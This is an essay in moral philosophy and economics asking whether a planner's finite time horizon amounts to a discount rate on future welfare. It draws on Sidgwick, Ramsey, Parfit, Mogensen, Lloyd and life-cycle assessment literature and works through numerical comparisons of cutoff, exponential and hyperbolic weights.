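# Whether a finite planning horizon amounts to a moral discount rate

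## How a planner weighs the future

A planning horizon is the point in the future at which a decision-maker stops counting consequences. An engineer may compare two bridges by their costs over sixty years, and a chess program may search only twelve moves ahead. A discount rate also lowers the weight of later consequences, but gradually, by some percentage for each year of delay. The philosophers Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Derek Parfit condemned discounting people's welfare merely because they live later. A horizon gives no weight to anything beyond it, which may be an extreme case of the discounting they condemned, or a reasonable way of coping with uncertainty or a limited capacity to calculate.

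### Weights and their shapes

Any person, government or program that compares actions by their consequences has to decide how much each later step counts. Suppose a town council must choose between rebuilding a sea wall and patching it. Rebuilding costs more now but prevents floods for decades. To weigh the cost against the benefit, the council must give some weight to a flood forty years away, even if it gives the same weight to a flood tomorrow.

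Economists usually write the comparison as a sum. For each step they add up the welfare of everyone alive at that step, meaning how well those people's lives are going. They multiply the result by a weight w(t), where t is the number of steps from now, and then add the steps together:

total value = w(0) × welfare now + w(1) × welfare at step 1 + w(2) × welfare at step 2 + …

The weight function is the list of weights. Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economic and ethical debate, that including weights in the sum doesn't commit anyone to discounting, since every weight could equal 1. The sum does rest on other assumptions, such as that a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. Greaves treats disputes about those assumptions as largely separate from the one about time.

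A cutoff is a weight function equal to 1 before some step T and 0 from T on. The horizon is T, and the tail is everything that happens at or after step T.

Exponential weights shrink by the same proportion at every step. The ratio of each step's weight to the previous step's is the discount factor, γ, so the weight at step t is γᵗ. The discount rate, r, expresses the same thing as a percentage, with γ = 1/(1 + r), so a factor of 0.98 corresponds to a rate of about 2.04 percent. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, describes such a rate as a hurdle. The planner will approve a policy that takes one unit of welfare from people at this step only if it gives at least 1 + r units to people at the next step.

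Hyperbolic weights follow a formula such as 1/(1+kt), where k is a constant. They fall quickly at first and slowly later. With k = 0.02, the discount rate per step starts at 2 percent and falls to 1 percent by step 50 and 0.4 percent by step 200. Psychologists and economists took an interest in this shape because people's choices often fit it. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*, report that apparently hyperbolic behaviour is common in experiments with small payments hours, days or months apart, and that the yearly rates people apply over these delays can be around 30 percent.

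The table compares a cutoff at T = 50 with exponential and hyperbolic weights that both initially fall by about 2 percent per step.

| Step t | Cutoff at T = 50 | Exponential, γ = 0.98 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1+0.02t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.20 |

Fifty steps at full weight add up to 50, and so do the exponential weights when summed over all future steps. The planner with the cutoff therefore has the same total concern for the future, but gives all of it to the steps before step 50. The hyperbolic weights shrink too slowly to have a finite total.

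Suppose an action costs one unit of welfare now and yields three units later. If the benefit arrives at step 49, all three planners approve, and the planner with the cutoff approves most strongly, valuing the benefit at 3 while the exponential planner values it at 1.1. If the benefit arrives at step 51, the exponential and hyperbolic planners value it almost the same as before and still approve, but the planner with the cutoff values it at zero and refuses. A cutoff therefore gives more weight than ordinary discounting to people just inside the horizon, but that weight drops abruptly to zero at the edge instead of declining gradually.

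For the exponential planner, a benefit at step 200 must be about 57 units to justify a loss of one unit now, compared with 5 units for the hyperbolic planner. Greaves notes that at a constant rate of 3 percent a year, the weight on future benefits is well below 0.1 after a century and essentially zero after two. In practice, steady discounting can therefore make a planner disregard the distant future about as thoroughly as a cutoff does. The two still differ in principle, because a large enough benefit at step 200 can change the exponential planner's choice, while the planner with the cutoff ignores any benefit at that step.

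### Discounting money and discounting welfare

Most of the discount rates that governments and economists publish apply to money or goods. Such a rate is a consumption discount rate, consumption being the goods and services that people enjoy. It can be well above zero even if the planner cares equally about everyone at every date. The reason lies in a formula named after Ramsey, who worked on how much a nation ought to save:

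consumption discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the percentage by which a unit of welfare loses weight each year only because it comes later, with its probability and the recipients' circumstances held fixed. The yearly growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound becomes less useful to people as they get richer. If η is 0, an extra pound does a rich person as much good as a poor one. If η is 1, it does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

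The formula comes from comparing the value of a pound next year with that of a pound today. People next year will be richer by the growth rate g, so an extra pound will add only 1/(1+g)^η as much to their welfare as it would today. A planner with pure time preference also divides that gain by 1+δ, so next year's pound is worth 1/[(1+δ)(1+g)^η] of today's. When the percentages are small, the denominator is very close to 1 + δ + η × g, which makes the discount rate very close to δ + η × g.

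Only δ is pure time preference. The other term depends on how rich the recipients are, and the same reasoning applies to two people living at the same time. Greaves illustrates this with a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson, in which someone carries money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket. If the richer person has £50,000 and the poorer one £20,000, somebody who thinks the transfer is worthwhile until 60 percent of the money leaks away has an η of 1.

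If people were poorer in the future, η × g would be negative, and a planner with no pure time preference would value a future pound more than a present one. Pure time preference, by contrast, gives later people less weight whether they are rich or poor.

A high published rate is therefore weak evidence of a bias against the future. Greaves tabulates the figures behind several well-known rates. The French Lebègue report of 2005 set δ at zero but reached 4 percent because it combined growth of 2 percent with an η of 2. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used a δ of 0.1 percent, growth of 1.3 percent and an η of 1, which gives 1.4 percent. The two hardly differ on the moral question of δ, but the French rate is nearly three times Stern's.

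HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), guidance for civil servants, builds Britain's official discount rate of 3.5 percent from 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe and 2 percent for rising wealth. At that rate, a benefit worth £1 in thirty years counts as 36 pence today. It would count as 86 pence with pure time preference alone, 74 pence with the catastrophe allowance alone and 55 pence with the wealth term alone. The Treasury drops the wealth term for health benefits, reasoning that an extra year of life does not become less valuable to people as their incomes rise, so a health benefit worth £1 in thirty years counts as 64 pence today.

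The headline rate has since come down to 3 percent. University of York (2026) reported in November that the Chancellor had confirmed the change in the Budget after an independent review. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) had recommended leaving pure time preference at 0.5 percent. Most of its proposed reduction came from a new deduction of half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, since an investment made today does more good if the people who benefit turn out to be poor. The proposal gave future benefits more weight without changing how much their date matters morally.

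### Three readings of a low weight

A planner who has already accounted for the effect of wealth may still put a weight below 1 on future welfare itself to express a judgment about what matters, to reflect what is likely, or to shorten a calculation.

On the reading about what matters, later welfare is worth less. Kelleher describes a policy that costs one present person a unit of welfare and gives a unit to another present person. A planner with positive pure time preference is indifferent to this policy, but objects if the only change is that the unit goes to a future person instead. Ramsey called this attitude ethically indefensible.

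A planner who uses the weight to express probability values later welfare just as much but is unsure it will ever occur. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance that everything ends at each step, is 2 percent. The chance of reaching step 10 is then 0.82, and the chance of reaching step 200 is 0.018. These are the exponential weights in the table. Freeman and Groom accept that the algebra is the same in both cases but insist that the meaning differs, because the hazard rate is "a probability of existence" and not part of pure time preference. They also think the Treasury invited confusion by adding its allowance for catastrophe to its pure time preference and giving the total a single symbol. The confusion appears in Greaves's table, which lists the pure time preference in the 2003 British guidance as 1.5 percent, although that figure is the total.

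These two planners assign the same weights but respond differently to news. If both learn that a benefit at step 49 is sure to arrive, the planner who was allowing for risk will raise the benefit's weight from 0.37 to 1, while the planner with pure time preference will leave it at 0.37.

A planner may also give later welfare a smaller weight as a shortcut, because the full calculation is impossible or not worth the trouble, while still believing that this welfare matters fully and will probably occur. For example, if welfare continues forever and every step has a weight of 1, the sum may not converge, and some economists have taken this as a reason for a positive δ. Greaves reports the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that any positive rate, however small, would solve the problem, and remarks that the theorems give no ground for objecting to a rate of 10^−100 percent a year. A rate that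 small would keep the sums finite but make no practical difference for an unimaginably long time.

A planner who faces a small, constant risk of extinction could model the possible endings one by one, but it is easier to fold the risk into the discount factor. Freeman and Groom allow that this "may be a useful shortcut". It stops being useful if the risk changes over time or if the policy under study affects it. For example, the shortcut would work badly for evaluating an asteroid defence programme, because it assumes the risk is fixed when the programme is meant to change it. Whether to use the shortcut therefore depends on the errors it causes, and a planner who gains more time or a faster computer has reason to drop it.

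People's motives are often mixed. Someone who prefers £10 today to £11 next week may care less about next week, or may doubt that the experimenter will pay. Freeman and Groom note that complex choices, a shortage of cash and doubts about payment can each make behaviour look hyperbolic. The observed weight is the same in each case, but whether the moral objection applies depends only on the reason for that weight.

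The same is true of a cutoff. A council that did not care what happened after step 50 would use the weights in the table's cutoff column. So would controllers considering only the work of a satellite that is certain to burn up at step 50, and a chess player who can calculate only fifty moves. If the cutoff expresses what matters, the planner must care fully about people at step 49 and not at all about people at step 51. If it expresses a probability, the planner must be certain that the process will last until the horizon and then end. If it is a shortcut, the planner needs neither of these commitments, but does need some reason to think that ignoring later steps will not change which action comes out best.

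## The moral objection to favouring the near future

Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit all held that when people live makes no difference to how much their welfare matters. Each also accepted some reasons for giving later consequences less attention, such as doubt about whether they will happen. A finite planning horizon could therefore violate their principle or be justified by one of these reasons.

### Sidgwick's rule and Ramsey's assumption

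Sidgwick was a Victorian utilitarian, so he judged actions by how much happiness they produce for everyone they affect. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), he treated impartiality as an application of a wider rule, that it can't be right to treat two people differently if their cases are alike in every way that matters. He also wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than another's unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case.

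In a short passage on posterity, Sidgwick asked how far we should consider the interests of future people when these seem to conflict with the interests of people now alive. He answered that the time at which someone exists cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view, so a utilitarian must care about posterity as much as about contemporaries. He made an exception for uncertainty, since we are less sure how our actions will affect later people and whether those people will exist at all. This uncertainty affects how likely an action is to do good but not how valuable the good would be, so someone certain of a distant effect would have no reason to discount it.

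Sidgwick also accepted some favouritism in private life. Most people don't condemn a person for giving money or kindness unequally, and Sidgwick thought there were good utilitarian reasons not to. Freedom of action makes people happy, and ordinary affection prompts them to do a great deal of good. A grandmother may therefore leave her savings to her own grandchildren. On Sidgwick's view, a government has less room for favouritism, because justice includes avoiding arbitrary inequality in making laws as well as in administering them.

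Ramsey (1928) stated the objection more harshly but argued for it less. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* set out to calculate how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey assumed that the nation does not discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones, and he blamed such discounting on "the weakness of the imagination". The remark takes up half a sentence in a list of assumptions, and he offered no further defence of it.

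The assumption has demanding consequences. Ramsey used "Bliss" for the highest level of enjoyment that a community could reach or approach by accumulating wealth. Under his rule, the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. He illustrated this with a family with an income of £500 a year. If the family spends £200, it enjoys 3 units of welfare, which is 5 short of Bliss at 8 units. An extra pound of spending would then add about 1/60 of a unit, and 300 × 1/60 = 5, so the family should save the other £300. Ramsey conceded that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

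In the second part of the paper, Ramsey nevertheless worked out what happens if a community discounts later welfare at a constant rate. He distinguished this rate from the discount rate for money, which depends on the interest a lender can earn. He found that if the discount rate on welfare is higher than the interest rate, the community runs down its capital and its consumption falls towards bare subsistence.

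Ramsey called the chance that wars and earthquakes will destroy a nation's savings the most serious factor he had neglected, and he treated it separately from discounting. He also solved the problem for a person who lives only T years. That person's plan ends after T years but leaves a sum to heirs, so it still provides for people who live afterwards.

Ramsey had taken a different line three years earlier. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, quotes a 1925 talk in which Ramsey told the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this event "at compound interest is almost nothing". Dasgupta considers three explanations. Ramsey may have changed his mind, or he may have presented a more respectable view for a journal. The third, which the economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggested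 and Dasgupta finds entirely convincing, is that the talk described Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper concerned a public one. If Akao is right, Ramsey objected to a planner discounting the future on behalf of other people, but not to individuals discounting it for themselves.

### Parfit's six arguments

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit (1983) argued against the social discount rate, a fixed yearly percentage by which governments reduce all future costs and benefits. He granted that remoteness in time roughly corresponds with other facts that do matter morally. He examined six arguments for the rate and gave nearly all of them the same reply. If a planner has reason to care less about an effect because it is improbable or because its recipients are rich, the planner should discount for improbability or wealth. Discounting for time misdescribes that reason, and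 it gives the wrong answer whenever the reason doesn't correspond with the date, as when a distant effect is just as probable as a near one.

The argument from democracy is an exception, because Parfit thought it answered a different question. On this argument, if most voters care less about the further future, their government should too. Parfit replied that this concerns whether a government may overrule the majority, not whether the majority is right. A committed democrat could still think the majority wrong if, for example, it wanted an aggressive war and cared nothing about the foreigners the war would kill.

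Another argument appeals to opportunity costs. Money that arrives early can earn a return, so it is worth more than the same sum later. Parfit accepted this about money but pointed out that many benefits can't be invested. If a new airport destroys a beautiful stretch of countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it every year, and they could not have invested one year's enjoyment to get more later.

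Parfit made the same point about injuries, using a policy that might cause genetic deformities. Suppose the government will pay each victim $100,000. At 10 percent interest, it must set aside about $90,900 now for a child born next year, but only about $14,900 for a child born in twenty years. The later injury is cheaper to compensate, which is a reason to worry less about it now. That reason disappears if the government will never pay, perhaps because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused. A planner who had built it into a discount rate might not notice, and would go on treating the later deformity as much less important. He put the difference at a factor of ten, although at 10 percent it is closer to six.

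Parfit said less about the argument that later generations will be richer, since he accepted most of it. An extra pound benefits a richer person less, and he also mentioned the view that an equal gain in welfare matters less if it goes to someone better off. Both are reasons to discount for wealth, and neither applies if our successors are poorer than we are.

### Probability, sacrifice and special relations

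The remaining arguments are harder to dismiss, and people who defend planning horizons often use versions of them.

According to the argument from probability, remote effects deserve less weight because they are less likely to occur. Parfit separated the question of whether predictions about the further future are less likely to be correct from the question of whether a correct prediction deserves less weight because it concerns the further future. The answer to the first is often yes, but that does not support answering yes to the second.

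Parfit's example was radiation escaping from stored waste. By his reckoning, a planner who discounts by 5 percent a year would rather prevent a single death next year than a billion deaths 400 years from now. The correct figure is about 285 million, because welfare loses weight by a factor of 1.05 each year over a gap of 399 years. The factor reaches a billion only after about 425 years. Parfit's point still holds, because hardly anyone would let 280 million people die in order to save one person next year.

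A planner might have a better reason to worry less about the later escape. People may well invent a remedy for radiation sickness within 400 years, so an escape then might be much less likely to kill anyone. Parfit had no objection to discounting the later escape for this reason, however steeply, since deaths that never occur do not matter. He called this a probabilistic discount rate, to distinguish it from a temporal one.

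Discounting for probability and discounting for time can lead to opposite priorities, because some events become more likely with time. Suppose a waste container has a 1 percent chance of leaking in year 10 and a 90 percent chance of leaking in year 200, and a leak would kill 100 people in either year. A planner who discounts for probability expects 1 death in year 10 and 90 in year 200, and concentrates on the later leak. A planner who instead discounts the 100 deaths for time at 5 percent a year, hoping this will account for the uncertainty, counts them as 61 in year 10 and 0.006 in year 200, and concentrates on the earlier leak.

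The argument from excessive sacrifice starts from results like Ramsey's. If every future year counts fully, a small benefit that continues indefinitely can outweigh any sacrifice now. The economist Kenneth Arrow put a number on this. Suppose a community lives on the returns from its capital, which earns r a year. If the community saves a share s of its income, its capital grows by s × r a year. Ramsey's mathematics implies that consumption should grow by (r − δ)/η a year, with δ for pure time preference and η, as before, for the falling value of extra money. For capital and consumption to grow together, the share saved must be

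s = (r − δ)/(η × r)

With no pure time preference, the community must save 1/η of its income for ever, which is two thirds if η is 1.5. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, reports that Arrow called a savings rate of at least two thirds an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". If capital earns 4 percent, a pure time preference of 2 percent would halve the required share to one third.

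Parfit thought that people who find such demands unacceptable really believe that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount for its successors, not that future benefits steadily lose importance. They could simply apply that limit instead of a discount rate, which also affects choices between options that demand equal sacrifice. For example, a government might be able to prevent either a disaster that will kill 1,000 people in 50 years or, for the same money, one that will kill a million people in 250 years. At an annual discount rate of 5 percent, the million later deaths count for no more than 58 of the earlier ones, so the government would prevent the smaller disaster.

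The last argument is based on special relations. Most people think they may, or even should, give some priority to their own children, and somewhat less to their grandchildren. Since generations follow one another, concern that declines with kinship would also decline with time, and Parfit admitted that this correlation is more secure than those in the other cases. He still thought, for two reasons, that a standard discount rate was the wrong way to express this declining concern.

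Concern for kin does not justify a standard discount rate, partly because such concern should level off. Parents may care more about their children than about their grandchildren, but Parfit doubted that anyone should care more about the fifteenth generation than about the sixteenth. A standard rate keeps reducing the weight given to each later generation. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit added a lower limit. Mogensen quotes his view that how our acts affect strangers should matter to us at least a little, and that effects on our own descendants should matter no less. Tyler Cowen and Parfit reprinted the discussion in 1992.

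Parfit's other reason is that special relations may make no difference when our acts could inflict severe harms. The United States may generally put its own citizens first, but suppose it resumes atmospheric nuclear tests and expects the fallout to kill several people. Parfit thought it would be wrong to move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the dead would be foreigners, and that the same might hold for harms to remote descendants. *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (Parfit 1981), an abridged early version, states the claim about special relations without qualification. By 1983 he was a little more cautious and called it plausible.

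After rejecting all six arguments, Parfit conceded that they might justify using a discount rate as "a crude rule of thumb". He expected the rule to often give wrong answers, and preferred to judge each underlying reason separately. He also compared time with space. The people we owe most to tend to live near us, often in the same building, yet nobody proposes to discount the effects of our acts by some percentage per yard.

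### Moving a death across the horizon

Sidgwick's rule about like cases and Parfit's separation of timing from the factors that usually accompany it together suggest a test for pure time preference. The test is to change only the date of an event, keeping the same size, probability and affected people, including how rich they are and how they are related to the planner. If the planner then gives the event a different weight, the planner is favouring one time over another.

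Suppose two strangers, both thirty and in the same circumstances, will die from contaminated water unless the planner acts. One will die at step 49 and the other at step 51, and the planner can save only one. A planner who cares equally about all times could toss a coin. With the exponential weights from the earlier table, the later death counts for 96 percent as much as the earlier one, and with the hyperbolic weights it counts for 98 percent. A planner using either set of weights would save the earlier victim, but would switch if two people were going to die at step 51. A planner with a cutoff at T = 50 counts the earlier death fully and the later one not at all, so it would still save the one person at step 49 if a billion were going to die at step 51.

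On this test the cutoff does worse than any of the discount rates that Parfit attacked, but the failure is easy to miss because a death's weight changes only if the death moves across the horizon. A death moved from step 1 to step 49 keeps a weight of 1, whereas the exponential planner's weight for it falls from 0.98 to 0.37. A death moved from step 51 to step 500 keeps a weight of 0. A planner that compared only deaths within the first fifty steps would therefore appear impartial.

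The result of the test also depends on why the planner adopted the cutoff. A planner who adopted it to allow for risk, or as a shortcut, should give the later death full weight after learning that it is certain. If the planner accepts that the death will occur, that it is just as bad and that counting it would be easy, but still gives it no weight, the only remaining explanation is its date. Likewise, a planner who has already multiplied every consequence by its probability can't justify the cutoff as an allowance for risk, because the calculation already includes that allowance.

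Parfit's concession about rules of thumb therefore applies to a cutoff, but only when a planner uses it to avoid work on effects that are negligible or impossible to foresee. Once somebody points to a particular death at step 51, the rule has failed in the way Parfit expected, and the planner has to set it aside.

The arguments for a social discount rate also give little support to a cutoff. One argument is that discounting limits how much the present generation must sacrifice. A cutoff does limit this, because it excludes all claims from people beyond it, but Parfit's choice between two disasters arises again at the cutoff. If preventing a minor disaster at step 49 takes the same sacrifice as preventing a major one at step 51, a planner with a cutoff at step 50 prevents the minor one, even though this spares nobody any sacrifice. The cutoff also doesn't limit what the present generation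 owes to people at step 49, who count as fully as the people making the sacrifice.

### Reasons to care more about people close in time

Several writers reply that the test treats the planner as a neutral observer, when real people have relationships with some generations and not others. The philosopher Simon Caney gives the usual argument for neutrality, which is that a person's place in time doesn't make them more deserving or their needs more pressing, so it can't be the right kind of property to affect their moral status. Mogensen replies that caring less about someone does not require thinking that they have a lower status. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, without supposing that other people matter less in themselves or that everybody should share his priorities. His reasons for favouring her are agent-relative, meaning that they depend on who is acting, whereas agent-neutral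 reasons are the same for everybody.

This distinction affects how to read the weighted sum that economists use. In *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, Kelleher (2017) argues that the standard philosophical account attributes to economists a commitment they need not accept. Mogensen explains that philosophers tend to assume the sum must measure value from no one's particular viewpoint, when economists could also use it to describe what a particular generation has reason to do. Kelleher considers three further objections to pure time preference and finds that it might still be defensible in some circumstances. But he closes with an argument that, if sound, would be decisive against pure time preference as economists generally use it. So he has shown at most that some unequal weights might be permissible.

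Arrow's support for discounting is less straightforward than the savings figure suggests. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, writes that the discount rate only partly reflects concern about equity between generations, because it also reflects expected returns on capital and expected income growth. Mogensen names him among the economists who have suggested that partiality between generations might justify a positive δ. A generation that objects to saving two thirds of its income is complaining about its own burden, which may entitle it to put its own welfare ahead of everyone else's. But that complaint gives it no reason to rank people at step 49 above people at step 51 when neither group is doing the saving.

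Mogensen extends the idea of partiality into a view he calls discounting for kinship. The next generation is our children, or our nieces and nephews, and each later generation is more distantly related to us, so we may give each one somewhat less weight than the last. Time only stands in for relatedness here, so the view passes the test once the relationships are held equal.

The argument that partiality towards our descendants justifies favouring the near future faces a difficulty, because most future people are not descended from any particular planner. A citizen of a rich country who must choose between helping poor people abroad today and protecting poor people abroad from climate change in a century is equally unrelated to both groups. Mogensen responds by asking what everyone now alive has reason to do together. He imagines two parents, Hiroko and Nadezhda, who can save two of three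 drowning people only by cooperating. The three are Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to both parents. Neither parent has any reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Mogensen suggests that the present generation may likewise have a shared reason to favour the next generation, its children, over more distant ones. He leaves open exactly who belongs to this community and how its reasons bind its individual members.

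Harry Lloyd (2021) rejects the test itself. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* defends Robust Temporalism, the view that closeness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. In Lloyd's main example, a person locked for life in a military bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many people think it right to save the smaller town.

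That intuition requires only a mild preference for the near future. If the duty grows in proportion to the number of lives, saving the smaller town means counting a life in seventy years for less than five sixths of a life in five days, a discount rate of about 0.26 percent a year. Lloyd also stipulates that the two towns are very similar, so that people can picture both equally well. This is meant to answer Ramsey's charge of weak imagination, and does weaken it. But people may still wonder whether somebody else might disarm the second missile in the next seventy years, whatever the example stipulates. Lloyd's evidence is a series of conversations, and formal surveys have asked related questions.

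Lloyd compares closeness in time with friendship and nationality to explain why it should matter. Each of us can influence only some events, since nobody can change the past or send a signal faster than light. Two people who live at nearly the same time can influence much the same events. Lloyd thinks they share a moral burden, and that sharing it may give them special duties to each other.

The comparison is a little weak, because friends have a history together, while the person in the bunker and the residents of the nearer town may have nothing in common except events that both could affect. Lloyd admits to having no exact definition of how far the sets of events that two people could affect overlap. The argument also covers only moral agents, who have duties of their own, so it gives no reason to prioritise a suffering animal today over one next century.

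### From less weight to no weight

Even if Mogensen and Lloyd are right, their arguments favour weights that decline and then level off well above zero.

Mogensen derives the lower limit by comparing descendants with living strangers. In his view, kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, and as kinship weakens, only the addition shrinks. He tests the idea on a pure time preference of 1.5 percent a year. After 500 years, that rate would make the welfare of one of us count as much as that of 1,710 descendants. By the same standard, we would have to rank one of us above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight on a descendant's welfare should never fall below 1/500.

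Mogensen argues that this limit holds even from the standpoint of all humanity, from which nobody alive is a stranger. We might have discovered human beings living on other planets, and the mere fact that we haven't can't affect how steeply we may discount our descendants.

Lloyd argues that the weight given to future lives must level off above zero. If two options are both postponed by the same number of years, a consistent planner should go on ranking them in the same order. Only exponential weights guarantee this, and they approach zero. With a discount factor of 0.98, the weight drops below one billionth at step 1,026, so the planner would save one person now rather than a billion people then. Lloyd finds that extremely implausible at any distance in time, and so gives up consistency. Lloyd bases the lower limit on a general duty to save anyone at all, which we have in addition to our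 special duties.

Ramsey had already noticed the problem with giving up consistency. If the discount rate were higher for the first fifty years than afterwards, he wrote, people in 1928 would compare the year 2000 with 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one. Mogensen and Lloyd both accept this inconsistency. Mogensen argues that society consists of different people at different times, with different loyalties, so it need not keep its priorities fixed as one person should. Lloyd imagines a man who endows a museum for his present wife, an archaeologist, although he knows that he will later marry a cancer researcher and owe more to her. These replies may excuse weights that change gradually as people and relationships change, but they don't explain why anyone's weight should drop to zero at a particular step.

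Kinship could hardly explain the cutoff, because it doesn't change when the cutoff falls. Suppose each step is a year and the planner has a ten-year-old daughter. Under a cutoff at T = 50, her welfare counts fully when she is 59 and not at all when she is 61, though she is still the planner's daughter. Lloyd's account ties the strength of a duty to distance in time itself, so it allows her claim to weaken, but the overlap between her region of influence and the planner's barely changes in those two years.

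The drop in weight at the horizon is also too large. Mogensen thinks that common sense lets a parent buy an expensive present instead of helping desperately poor children abroad, which may amount to giving the parent's own child hundreds or thousands of times more weight. That weighting is still finite, whereas under a cutoff no number of people beyond the horizon can outweigh one person inside it. Somebody could try to defend the cutoff by denying that we owe anything to people outside our own circle, but on that view it would be wrong to give full weight to every living stranger, as the cutoff does.

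Giving zero weight to harms after the cutoff is even harder to accept when the harms are grave. Suppose that an engineer can save money by burying waste in a container that is certain to fail at step 51 and poison a village. Under a cutoff at step 50, the cheaper container is the better choice. Parfit's remarks about nuclear tests count directly against this verdict, although Mogensen disputes them, pointing out that special relationships clearly affect the ethics of harm. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but would judge the act very differently if the one were the driver's own child.

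Mogensen also raises the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. A large policy changes who meets whom and so which children are born. After a few centuries, everyone alive may owe their existence to the policy, and some philosophers conclude that it can't have harmed them. Mogensen infers only that the idea of harm becomes difficult to apply, not that their suffering is unimportant. The difficulty hardly arises for the village, because many of the people poisoned at year 51 could be alive today.

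The trolley example doesn't support the engineer either. It shows that a close relationship can give us extra reason not to harm someone, but we could still owe every stranger a fixed minimum. Lloyd leaves open how far the duty not to kill weakens with time, and reports that some people think it weakens faster than the duty to save. But Lloyd keeps the weights above zero by appealing to a general duty to rescue strangers, and a general duty not to kill them is, if anything, less controversial. It would be odd if the duty not to poison the villagers ended at step 50 while the duty to rescue them continued.

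## Whether a cutoff is mathematically a discount rate

Parfit argued against discount rates. The arithmetic gives little support to the objection that his arguments don't apply to a planner's cutoff because it only marks where the calculation stops.

The discount rate between two neighbouring steps is the earlier weight divided by the later one, minus 1. With a cutoff at T = 50, every step from 0 to 49 has a weight of 1, so the rate between them is 1/1 − 1 = 0. Between steps 49 and 50 the weight drops from 1 to 0. The rate grows without limit as the later weight approaches 0, so at the cutoff it is infinite. In terms of Kelleher's hurdle, no benefit at step 50 is large enough to justify any loss at step 49. From step 50 on, every weight is 0, which is consistent with any discount rate.

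Discount factors can describe the same cutoff without an infinite rate. The factor is 1 between steps inside the horizon and 0 for the step that crosses its edge. Each step's weight is the product of all the factors up to it, so that single zero gives every later step a weight of zero.

### A boundary or a valuation

Life-cycle assessors, who add up the environmental harm a product causes from raw material extraction to waste disposal, have debated this question. Some of that harm, such as metals leaking from a landfill, can occur centuries later, and assessors often leave out everything after a chosen date. In *Discounting and the Environment*, Hellweg, Hofstetter and Hungerbühler (2003) called such cutoffs a special case of discounting, with a rate of zero up to the horizon and an infinite rate afterwards. They also concluded that assessors should not apply pure time preference to harms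 that fall on future generations, so on their view a cutoff needs some other justification.

Lueddeckens, Saling and Guenther (2021), in *Discounting and life cycle assessment*, reject the classification of a time horizon as a form of discounting. They describe a horizon as a boundary around the system under study. Assessors set it when they define the scope of their work, as they do with physical boundaries that exclude less important emissions. They say discounting expresses how much a particular decision-maker values benefits at different times. They think assessors can base a horizon on objective criteria and standardise it, but that nobody can standardise a discount rate.

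One way to test their reply is to check whether calling the cutoff a boundary changes any decision. Suppose an assessor compares two pipes. Pipe A releases 10 units of a toxin during manufacture. Pipe B releases 6 units during manufacture and another 40 when it corrodes in year 120. Counting all emissions equally gives totals of 10 and 46 and favours pipe A. An assessor who draws a boundary at year 100 gets totals of 10 and 6 and recommends pipe B. An assessor who includes year 120 but multiplies its emissions by zero gets the same totals and recommends the same pipe. The two methods will agree for any pair of products, because leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as multiplying it by zero.

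Lueddeckens and colleagues present a formula by the economist Paul Samuelson as the basis of modern discounting. It adds up welfare from step 0 to a final step T, using exponential weights. A planner could write the same total as an endless sum with exponential weights up to T and zeros after it. Choosing a rate and choosing a horizon are separate decisions, as Lueddeckens and colleagues insist, but both are decisions about weights. Both can also be standardised, so standardisation does not distinguish them. The British Treasury publishes a standard discount rate, and a standard horizon makes every assessor give later harm zero weight.

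Their reply is more persuasive about the reasons for a horizon. One criterion they suggest is how long an impact lasts. If the toxin breaks down completely within eighty years of its release and neither pipe releases any after manufacture, a boundary at year 100 leaves out nothing, so the weight given to later years doesn't affect the answer. They also suggest basing horizons on political goals, but a horizon set by a government's 2050 target could leave out harm from a leak in 2051.

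Lueddeckens and colleagues also recommend leaving discounting out of assessments that inform people, such as environmental labels and footprints, but using it in assessments that help people choose between alternatives. A label can accurately give a pipe's emissions over a hundred years without implying anything about the importance of later emissions. But when a buyer uses the label to choose between two pipes, emissions after that period have zero weight in the choice, whatever the assessor intended.

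General definitions of discounting include cutoffs. Jamison and Jamison (2010), in *Characterizing the Amount and Speed of Discounting Procedures*, count any set of weights as a discounting procedure if it starts at 1, never falls below 0 and never rises. A cutoff meets all three conditions, but it is not what most people mean by a discount rate.

### Looking for an equivalent rate

People sometimes want to know what ordinary discount rate a fifty-year horizon corresponds to. The simplest approach is to match the total weight, as the earlier table did with a cutoff at T = 50 and a factor of 0.98. For any horizon, the cutoff's weights add up to T and the exponential weights to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Setting the two totals equal gives

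γ = 1 − 1/T, or r = 1/(T − 1)

A 20-year horizon corresponds to a discount rate of 5.3 percent a year, a 50-year horizon to 2.04 percent, a 100-year horizon to 1.0 percent and a 500-year horizon to 0.2 percent.

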